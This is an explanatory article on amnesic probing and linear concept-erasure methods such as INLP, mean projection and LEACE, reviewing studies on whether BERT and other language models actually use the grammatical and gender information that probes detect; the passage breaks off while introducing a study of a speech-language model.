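# Amnesic probing and iterative nullspace projection: testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

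## What a successful probe shows, and what it leaves open

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network uses information that its internal states contain. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They deleted the information using iterative nullspace projection, an algorithm from the same year, and then checked whether the model's predictions changed.

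Amnesic probing addresses a limitation of probes, the small classifiers that researchers have used since about 2015 to detect grammatical and other properties in the internal representations of language models. A probe can show that a property is detectable in those representations, but not whether the model uses it. Early probing work largely assumed that it did.

### Representations and probes

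Much of this work has studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT by hiding some of the words in a text and adjusting the model's weights until it predicted the hidden words well from the rest. In the base version, each of twelve layers computes a vector of 768 numbers for every word, starting from the vectors of the layer below. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. Because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, "ran" has a different representation in "she ran home" than in "she ran a shop".

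The 768 numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether they encode part of speech in some form. The researcher freezes BERT's weights, runs the model on text in which linguists have already marked the parts of speech, and collects the representations. The probe learns to predict the marked label from the representation alone and is then tested on text it has not seen. The simplest probe is linear. For a representation *h*, it computes one score per label, *s* = *Wh* + *b*, where each row of *W* holds 768 weights for one label, and outputs the label with the highest score.

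Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes on the representations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. With twelve coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb, adjective and so on), the probe was right for 92.34% of words. This accuracy needs to be compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which here is 31.76%. With 45 finer labels, the probe scored 89.50% against a baseline of 13.22%. The probe for named entities (people, places, organisations) scored 93.53%, the highest of the six properties in the study, but its baseline was already 86.09% because most words are not names.

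For a tougher comparison, some researchers run the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probes extract a good deal of information even from these networks.

Some of the score can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from the representations of ELMo, another language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on the random labels and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8%, although the two were almost level on real parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%). This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but even a probe that memorised nothing would leave open what the model does with the property.

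### Encoded and used

A property is encoded in a representation if a probe can predict it from there better than the majority baseline. By that standard BERT plainly encodes part of speech. A model uses a property if the property's representation affects the model's own output on a task, which for BERT means the word it predicts. (Terminology varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) would withhold the word "encoded" until there is evidence of use; probing papers usually mean the weaker thing.)

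A probe can find a property that BERT does not use, because the probe is trained after BERT's training is over and never sees BERT's predictions. Suppose a representation consisted of only two numbers, the second of which was 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words. A probe could identify the nouns without error. But if the word-prediction layer multiplied that second number by zero, changing it would never affect a prediction, so the model would not be using the property the probe found.

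Or suppose that both numbers marked the nouns, but the prediction layer used only the first. Two probes, one for each number, would be equally accurate, but only one would identify what the model uses. Both situations can easily occur with 768 numbers, and a researcher can't tell from accuracy alone which one holds.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. The property may sit in the representation in a form that this kind of classifier cannot read.

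Knowing a hidden word's part of speech should help BERT predict the word. After "the old", for example, a noun is likely. But this usefulness would be evidence that BERT uses the part-of-speech information it encodes only if models tended to encode what is useful to them and drop the rest.

### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models for which a given property was useless and then probing for that property. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it undecided. The training data came from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 such pairs. A network called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and a classifier on top picks one of the three answers.

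They took three subsets of this collection. In the first, the main verb of every premise and hypothesis was in the past tense (69,652 pairs). In the second, every subject was singular (102,452 pairs), and in the third, every object was singular (43,178 pairs). If every sentence is in the past tense, tense cannot help distinguish an implication from a contradiction, so representing it would not help an encoder trained on those sentences do the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large random samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, in which tense and number vary.

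There were two types of encoder. A bag-of-words encoder adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. A BiLSTM reads the sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each step; the sentence vector is the average of these, their maximum in each dimension, or the last one. All the encoders started from GloVe, a set of word vectors that other researchers had computed from large amounts of text. After training, Ravichander and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units on separate sentences. Half of these sentences had one value of the property and half had the other, so the majority baseline was 50%. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, which rules out the kind of memorising that Hewitt and Liang had found.

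The probe read the useless properties about as well as the others:

| Encoder | Tense: constant / varying | Subject number: constant / varying | Object number: constant / varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82.20 / 82.36 | 75.69 / 76.55 | 74.38 / 75.49 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.79 / 82.93 | 78.81 / 79.53 | 75.48 / 76.11 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.04 / 81.14 | 79.51 / 78.56 | 72.44 / 74.79 |
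| BiLSTM, last | 78.44 / 80.43 | 78.90 / 81.52 | 72.82 / 72.65 |

(Probe accuracy in percent. "Constant" means that the property never varied in the encoder's training data.)

In ten of the twelve pairs, the encoder trained with the property held constant scores lower, so there may be a small real effect. But the largest gap is 2.6 points, and every score is more than 22 points above the baseline. On the inference task, the encoders trained on constant data did as well as the others or better when all test sentences shared the same value (65.08% against 63.53% for the averaging BiLSTM and tense), as one would expect if tense didn't help with the task.

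A parser sorted the sentences, and its labels agreed with the reference labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences presumably ended up in the past-tense set. Scattered errors like these seem unlikely to explain scores this close.

The information that the task doesn't require comes largely from the GloVe word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word vectors from random numbers and trained them only on the inference task, the probe's accuracy on tense for the averaging BiLSTM fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. A probe on a trained encoder therefore detects a mixture of what the encoder learned from the main task and what the word vectors already contained. Some of the information remained even with random starts, with accuracy between about 61 and 64% on tense for every encoder and between 67 and 71% on subject number. Whether the property had varied in training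 again made almost no difference (63.07% against 63.75% for the averaging BiLSTM on tense).

To study this remainder in isolation, they built an artificial task from strings of the letters *a* and *b*. A premise implies a hypothesis if the two strings begin with the same letter, so *b* implies *ba* but not *ab*. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first position in a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A BiLSTM learned the task to 100% accuracy, and a probe on its vectors then detected the presence of *c* 90.3% of the time, against a majority baseline of 50.2%. In another version, *c* appeared in every string that began with *a* and in no others, which made it useful for the task. The probe scored 91.1% there, so its accuracy hardly distinguished a useful feature from an irrelevant one.

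Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the BiLSTM's representation between 10 and 600 units. Accuracy on the main task stayed the same, but the probe's accuracy on *c* dropped in the smaller networks. Apparently, smaller networks retain less information that is irrelevant to the task. Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its accuracy.

They also tried to remove *c* by retraining the encoder against a second classifier trained to detect it, but this failed. A new probe then predicted the random *c* with 94.5 to 100% accuracy, higher than before. Even a success would have been hard to apply to the original encoder, because retraining produces a different one.

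Training can also partly suppress properties that are irrelevant to the task. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image classifiers learned to sort pictures by one feature, such as shape, while texture and colour varied independently of the answer. Probes decoded the irrelevant features less accurately from the trained networks than from untrained ones, though still above chance.

### What carries over to BERT

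The experiments of Ravichander and colleagues show that a probe can score high on a property that was of no use in training, but not that any particular property goes unused in an ordinary model. The encoder that saw both tenses may well have relied on tense, and its probe score is no evidence either way. The design is also hard to apply to BERT, because nobody can assemble normal English text in which part of speech never varies. The experiments used bag-of-words and BiLSTM encoders, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, which include BERT and its successors, to later work.

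Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of how many brackets were open correlated at 0.67 with the true number, yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner, by contrast, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. These results don't establish that the models leave depth unused, because further interventions indicated that the deleted directions play some part in steering attention. Another limitation is that the models had only two layers.

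In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the model's vectors down into 16,384 features, then made two rankings, one by each feature's weight in the probe and the other by how strongly it affected the model's true-or-false answer. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

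The closest case to part of speech in BERT is grammatical number. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to be "is" because "author" is singular. One might expect BERT to take the number from the subject and any other word that agrees with it. Altering the number in the representations of those words would then change the verb BERT predicts, but altering it elsewhere would not. If a probe could also read the number from the remaining words, their representations would encode it without BERT using it there to choose the verb, and the probe's score would not show this.

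In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) flipped the number in BERT's representations from singular to plural or back. Flipping it at all positions in the eighth layer cut accuracy on verb forms from 91.7% to 15.4%, whereas flipping it at the subject alone cut accuracy to 57.5%. The difference came from sentences with a second cue, such as "the author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In those sentences, even flipping the number at both the subject and a verb like "admires" had no effect. The middle layers had spread the number over further positions, so an experimenter who alters one word at a time can miss that the model uses it. Hao and Linzen add that their approach can never prove that BERT does not use a property, because the probes behind the intervention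 may have missed part of it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm. For example, the linear probe of Elazar and colleagues identified a word's coarse part of speech from BERT's representation 84.40% of the time, even when the word itself was hidden. The information is therefore available where BERT has to predict the word, and the hypothesis is that BERT uses it. If so, removing it from the representation, without changing the model's weights, should change the prediction.

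## Removing a property from a representation

Testing this hypothesis requires removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations without changing the rest of their content. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced the method in *Null It Out* to keep information such as gender or race out of automated decisions about hiring and loans.

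### How INLP works

INLP trains a linear probe to predict the property, deletes from every vector the part that this probe relied on, and trains a new probe on what remains.

A linear probe with weights *W* and constants *b* gives a vector *x* the scores *Wx* + *b*. The nullspace of *W* is the set of vectors for which *Wx* = 0. Every vector in the nullspace gets the scores *b*, so the probe assigns them all the same label and cannot detect the property. INLP therefore replaces each vector with the closest vector in the nullspace, which is called orthogonal projection.

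For a property with two values, a single row of weights is enough. If *w* is that row, scaled to length 1, the projection is

*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Written out for one vector, this is *Px* = *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*: compute the score of *x* on *w*, then subtract that multiple of *w*.

If the vectors had three numbers instead of 768, the first probe might have the weights *w*₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector *x* = (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*w*₁ = (1.2, 1.6, 0) gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third number stays at 5 because *w*₁ gives it no weight. If the third number also differs between the classes, a second probe, trained on the projected vectors, might have the weights *w*₂ = (0, 0, 1). The projected vector scores 5 on this probe, and subtracting 5*w*₂ leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0).

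After these two rounds, every vector is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6, 0), so only one dimension of the original three is left. Each round removes one dimension if the property has two values. If it has more, *W* has a row for each value, and a round can remove up to that many dimensions.

The rounds continue until a new probe scores close to the majority baseline. Ravfogel and colleagues call the data linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the property from them more accurately than that baseline. INLP outputs a single matrix, the product of all the projections, which a researcher can apply to new vectors without knowing their labels.

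In a product of projections, a later one can undo the effect of an earlier one. With *w*₁ = (1, 0) and *w*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the first projection takes (3, 1) to (0, 1) and the second takes that to (−0.48, 0.36), which no longer scores zero on *w*₁. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP avoids this because its successive probes are orthogonal (*w*₁·*w*₂ = 0). The proof covers two-valued properties and probes that start from zero weights and learn by gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Each step of such training adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. In the second round, all the training vectors lie in the nullspace of *w*₁. Sums of their multiples also lie there, so *w*₂ does too.

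It follows that *P*₂*P*₁ = *I* − *w*₁*w*₁ᵀ − *w*₂*w*₂ᵀ, since the remaining term contains *w*₁·*w*₂ and vanishes. The order of the projections then makes no difference, and applying the product twice has the same effect as applying it once. In other words, the product is itself a projection, onto the vectors that score zero on every probe so far. (For cases the proof doesn't cover, their code computes the projection onto this shared nullspace directly.)

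They also prove that a round does limited damage, shortening the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their scores on *w*. Two words that the probe rates as equally male therefore stay exactly as far apart as before.

### The original tests

The first test used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female by their vectors' positions along the direction from "she" to "he", and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished the male words from the female ones with 100% accuracy, as expected, since the labels came from a linear measurement of the same vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell to 49.3%, no better than chance.

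A neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance. How much gender information appears to survive therefore depends on the classifier used.

Earlier work had removed hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". A linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7% accuracy after ten such differences were removed, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Apparently the vectors encode gender in many directions that the obvious word pairs miss.

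The second test was closer to practice. A linear classifier predicted which of 28 professions a person had from BERT's vector for a short biography, using a dataset of 393,423 biographies. It recognised some professions more reliably in men and others more reliably in women. The root-mean-square gap between the two recognition rates, taken over the professions, was 0.184. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of INLP and retrained the classifier on the resulting vectors. The gap fell to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

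Each round trained the gender probe on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because a probe can fail to find gender in the data as a whole and still find it among, say, the nurses. Some loss of accuracy in predicting profession is expected, since gender is a clue to profession. But 300 rounds can remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions, and we can't tell from the accuracy alone how much of the loss came from removing gender and how much from removing other information along with it.

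### Why it takes so many rounds

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, attribute INLP's many rounds to the type of classifier. INLP mostly used linear support vector machines, which place the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. Only the vectors nearest the boundary determine its position. The others, often the great majority, don't affect *w*, and after the projection they may still lie in different places depending on their class.

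Suppose that in the three-number example, the average vector for nouns and the average for all other words differ by (3, 4, 5). Projecting out *w*₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) reduces the difference to (0, 0, 5), which the second-round probe can still find. A single projection along (3, 4, 5) would remove the whole difference. It would take *x* = (2, 1, 5) to (−0.1, −1.8, 1.5) and leave the data with two dimensions, instead of the one left after two rounds.

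This is mean projection. With *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ for the averages of the two classes, the formula is

*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₂,  *Px* = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

For *n* classes it removes *n* − 1 directions, enough to make all the averages coincide. It requires no training, only averaging.

On the GloVe words, one mean projection lowered the accuracy of linear gender classification to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection replaced 8 of these 120 neighbours, and INLP replaced 43.

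In the original experiments, INLP raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that gender had been distorting the similarities. But one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave a correlation of 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions, regardless of what the removed dimensions encoded.

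### Equal averages and LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average vector. They define guarding by loss instead of accuracy. Vectors are guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear classifier does better than one that ignores the vector and always outputs the same scores.

If all classes have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the best classifier that gives every vector the same score. This is because a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector, and the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). When the class averages are equal, this lower bound is the loss of a classifier that gives every vector the same score. Conversely,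 if the averages differ, some linear classifier achieves a lower cross-entropy, the loss that most probes minimise in training.

It follows that mean projection guarantees linear guarding, which its inventors had shown only by experiment. A fixed number of INLP rounds carries no such guarantee. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier still beat the majority baseline. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), deleted 17. Its formula is

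*r*(*x*) = *x* − *A*⁻¹*QA*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *A* "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. *Q* projects onto the directions in which the class averages differ after whitening, and *A*⁻¹ reverses the whitening. (If the data don't vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) The formula computes the part of *x* that correlates with the property and subtracts it. Of all the linear maps that achieve guarding, with or without an added constant, this one changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

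A small example from the LEACE paper shows how LEACE differs from mean projection. One class consists of the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0), the other of (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second number to zero, which moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets the second number equal to the first, so both classes become (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both methods make the classes identical, but LEACE moves the vectors by an average squared distance of only 1, because the first number partly predicts the second and LEACE preserves that part.

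LEACE requires the covariances of the data, so it takes more computation than mean projection, but still only seconds. It can also lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of a model in turn, the vectors in some models grew out of control. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that mean projection and LEACE give clearer results than INLP in amnesic probing.

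On the biographies, LEACE removed a single dimension from BERT's vectors. The gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, a much smaller loss than with INLP. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier, the gap was 0.158, compared with 0.095 for INLP after retraining. INLP probably removed some gender information that LEACE left in place, because it ran many rounds within single professions.

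SPLICE, a newer linear method introduced by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, lets the researcher choose what to preserve. It guards the property as LEACE does, and also keeps the covariance between the vectors and a second label exactly the same. This is possible because guarding determines which directions must be removed, but not how to rearrange the rest of the vector. Holstege et al. prove that the choice of rearrangement doesn't change the predictions of a linear classifier that is then retrained without regularisation. It does matter in amnesic probing, where the model's weights stay frozen. The researcher has to choose the second label in advance, and SPLICE usually changes the vectors more than LEACE does.

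### What linear methods leave behind

Two groups of words can have the same average vector and still differ in ways a nonlinear probe can detect. Suppose nouns have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), other words have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four vectors are equally common. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn only to give even odds. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every noun and −1 for every other word, and a small neural network can learn to compute it.

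The same four vectors show that the two definitions of guarding differ. The linear rule "noun if the sum is greater than 1" is right for three of the four, against a majority baseline of 50%, even though no linear classifier can improve on the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above the other. Outliers can have a similar effect on mean projection by pulling a class's average away from most of its members. The 50.6% on GloVe suggests this is a minor problem in practice.

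Linear removal can leave nonlinear information about a property in the representation. On GloVe, a small network still predicted the removed property with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and only slightly lower accuracy, 81.6%, after mean projection. In amnesic probing, BERT's later nonlinear layers may therefore still recover a property that no linear probe can find at the layer where it was removed.

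In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used INLP and LEACE to remove three properties, including gender, from the representations of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then trained a small nonlinear network to predict each property from the altered vectors. On average, its accuracy was about 14 points above the majority baseline after INLP and 18 to 19 points above it after LEACE.

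The MANCE method trains a nonlinear probe and computes, for each vector, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It then moves the vector a short distance, using only the part of that direction along which neighbouring real representations also vary. This should keep the altered vectors similar to ones the model produces naturally. MANCE repeats this procedure many times and trains a new probe every eight rounds.

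The strongest version, which applies LEACE and a second linear step first, reduced a new probe's average accuracy to the baseline. This average covers the 37 of 39 combinations of model and property in which accuracy on a second property, such as profession, fell by no more than three points. The altered vectors have as many dimensions as the originals, so a researcher can put them back into the model, as amnesic probing requires.

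MANCE takes about eight minutes, while LEACE takes seconds. Avitan and colleagues showed that MANCE works against the type of network they used as a probe, but they did not prove that a different classifier would fail to find the property. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear classifier is infeasible without ruining the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated, because a representation could in principle contain a property in encrypted form.

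## Running the test and reading its result

Elazar and colleagues divide a model into an encoder *h*, which turns the input *x* into a representation *h*(*x*), and the rest of the model, *c*, which computes the output from that representation. Amnesic probing compares the normal output, *c*(*h*(*x*)), with the output that *c* computes after a property has been removed from *h*(*x*). The weights stay the same, so any difference must come from the change to the representation.

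### The procedure

The researcher chooses a layer and trains a probe on its representations. If the probe doesn't beat the majority baseline, the test stops there, since INLP would have nothing to remove. (Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model can't be using the property in that case, which is too strong, since a linear probe can miss it.)

If the probe succeeds, the next step is to remove the information it found. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on the vectors of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and stopped when a new probe scored within one point of the majority baseline on separate text. They then passed the altered vectors through any later layers of BERT and finally through its word-prediction layer.

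The simplest measure of the effect is the change in word-prediction accuracy. But accuracy depends only on the top-ranked word, so the test also uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all words. If BERT gives the word *w* the probability *P*(*w*) before removal and *Q*(*w*) after it, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) ln(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*))

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose that only two words have any probability, and that removal changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The top word stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

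### The two controls

Removing hundreds of directions from a vector can harm predictions whatever those directions encode. The random-direction control measures this damage. Elazar and colleagues drew as many random directions as INLP had removed, projected them out in the same way, and measured accuracy again. If removing the property reduces accuracy more than removing random directions does, they conclude that the removed directions matter for the task. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, deleting a few directions that encoded the distance between brackets had almost no effect, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy substantially.

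The removed directions may matter to the model for reasons other than the property. INLP removes anything that helps a linear probe predict the label, including features that only correlate with it. For example, a word's position in the sentence is a clue to its grammatical role, so removing grammatical role may also remove information about position.

The gold-label control therefore gives the true label back to the model. Elazar and colleagues assigned each label a vector of 32 numbers and appended the true label's vector to the altered representation. They trained these vectors together with an enlarged prediction layer and kept the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the missing label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. If it doesn't, INLP must have removed something that the label can't replace.

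This control is fairly easy to pass because the prediction layer gets extra training and the human-annotated labels are more accurate than BERT's own information. Adding the labels to intact representations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so accuracy can return to its original level even if the projection also removed some unrelated information.

As a further comparison, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove the meaningless labels that Hewitt and Liang assign to words at random. This did less damage than removing the real properties, but more than removing random directions. They consider it a poor control because a probe can learn the labels only by telling words apart, which word prediction also requires. Still, the result suggests that some of the damage from removing a real property may come from losing distinctions between individual words.

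### Six properties in BERT

The main experiment removed six properties from BERT's last layer: coarse part of speech, fine part of speech, named entities, dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. In this version, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high before the removal.

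| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction before | After removal | Random-direction control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
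| Phrase end | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

(Accuracies in percent, from Elazar and colleagues. The "before" figures differ slightly because the labels came from two text collections.)

The result is clear for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by 4.5. The KL divergence was 3.21 after removal and 0.36 under the control. Restoring the true labels raised accuracy to 97.26%, about as high as it would be with the labels added and nothing removed.

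BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden words rather than reproduce visible ones, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word masked. BERT predicted 56.98% of the masked words correctly. Accuracy fell to 33.28% after they removed coarse part-of-speech information, but only to 54.55% in the random-direction control. This supports the hypothesis that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict a hidden word. Providing the gold labels raised accuracy to 66.49%, well above the original level, presumably because the hidden word's true part of speech is more helpful than BERT's own estimate of it.

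Removing named-entity information had a smaller effect in the same direction. With masked words, the removal lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 48.39%, while the control lowered it to 56.88%.

Phrase boundaries are the main example of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't seem to use. A probe detected phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59.25%, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. This agrees with Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who found that encoders retain properties that are useless for their task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

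But this result is limited to visible words. With masked words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while removing random directions as a control lowered it to 57.46%. For phrase ends, accuracy was 56.19% after removal and 57.27% under the control. Removal did more damage than the control in both cases, which is evidence that the model uses the information, under the rule of Elazar and colleagues. But the differences are only about half a point and one point, and their tables give no margins of error, so the evidence is weak either way.

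### Dependency labels

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but their evidence is much weaker than for part of speech. There are 41 dependency labels, so each round of INLP can remove 41 directions, and 18 rounds left only 30 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell by 87.1 points, compared with 81.8 points when the removed directions were random. The extra 5.3 points are evidence that the model uses dependency information. However, the gold labels restored accuracy only to 73.78%, so INLP had removed much more than the dependency labels.

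With masked words, BERT's accuracy is 4.67% after both removal and the random-direction control, and the KL divergence is 7.77 in both cases. By the paper's rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. The paper lists 820 removed directions here, which is more than the vectors' number of dimensions, so INLP removed everything. If every vector is zero, BERT has to make the same prediction for every word, and 4.67% is presumably how often that prediction is right. The 20.46% under the gold-label control would then measure how well one can guess a word from its dependency label alone.

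BERT may still use dependency labels despite these results. Elazar and colleagues plotted accuracy after every round and observed a consistent gap between removal and the control, so the earlier rounds may provide better evidence, although probes could still partly recover the labels in those rounds.

Removing fine part of speech took nearly as many directions, 675, but gave a more informative result. With masked words, accuracy fell to 6.01%, compared with 24.69% under the control. Supplying the gold labels raised it to 59.51%, above the original 56.98% but below the 66.49% for coarse labels, even though fine labels carry more information. INLP had apparently also removed other useful information.

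### Does a better probe score mean more use?

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. They report a Spearman rank correlation of 8.5 (*p* = 0.871), which must be 0.085 multiplied by 100, since a rank correlation lies between −1 and 1. Ranking the properties in the table by probe accuracy and by word-prediction accuracy after removal gives a correlation of 0.086, which supports this reading.

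With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

The result also depends on how one measures probe success. Judged by its margin over the majority baseline, the probe did worst on named entities (7.4 points) and best on fine part of speech (76.3 points). The rank correlation between this margin and a property's importance, measured by the drop in word prediction, is 0.77. This isn't significant either, and it may be inflated because properties with more labels lose more directions. Elazar and colleagues warn that these unequal removals make it hard to compare the importance of different properties.

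Their more basic conclusion, that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses what the probe finds, requires only one counterexample, not a correlation. Phrase boundaries in the last layer, when the words are visible, are a reasonable counterexample.

### Which words and which layers

Removing part of speech lowers accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others, which the average effect doesn't show. With masked input, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, while removing random directions did not lower it (83.53%). Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.01% to 4.28%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%, and removing random directions caused a loss almost half as large.

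This makes sense because English has few determiners and conjunctions. Narrowing a hidden word down to a determiner leaves BERT with few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. After removal, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs in place of grammatical words, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of such predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

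Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed one distinction at a time. Removing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Removing the one for nouns lowered it to 55.79%, barely below the random-direction control (56.05% to 56.49%).

The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. With masked words, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the last layers. With visible words, removal did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy was 40.99 points lower than under the control, although probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy in every layer. So removing a property doesn't necessarily do the most damage in the layer where it is easiest to read. The exact pattern across layers is less certain,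 because INLP removed different numbers of directions from different layers.

Later layers can restore a property that was removed from an early layer. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on all the layers after it. When the words were visible, removal from any of the first seven layers left the later probes only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their normal accuracy, while removal from the upper layers left them 16.57 to 46.39 points below. When the words were masked, removal from layer 2 kept the accuracy of all later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%, close to the majority baseline of 31.76%.

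Later layers may use the nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind. They can also use the vectors of BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence, because Elazar and colleagues left those vectors unaltered. If accuracy doesn't fall after a property is removed from an early layer, the model may therefore have recovered the property and used it.

### Recent uses on decoder models

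Researchers have since applied the same test to decoder models, which generate text from left to right. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) studied Ultravox, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B that accepts speech directly. Billa tested whether it works like a speech recogniser that passes an internal transcript to an ordinary language model.

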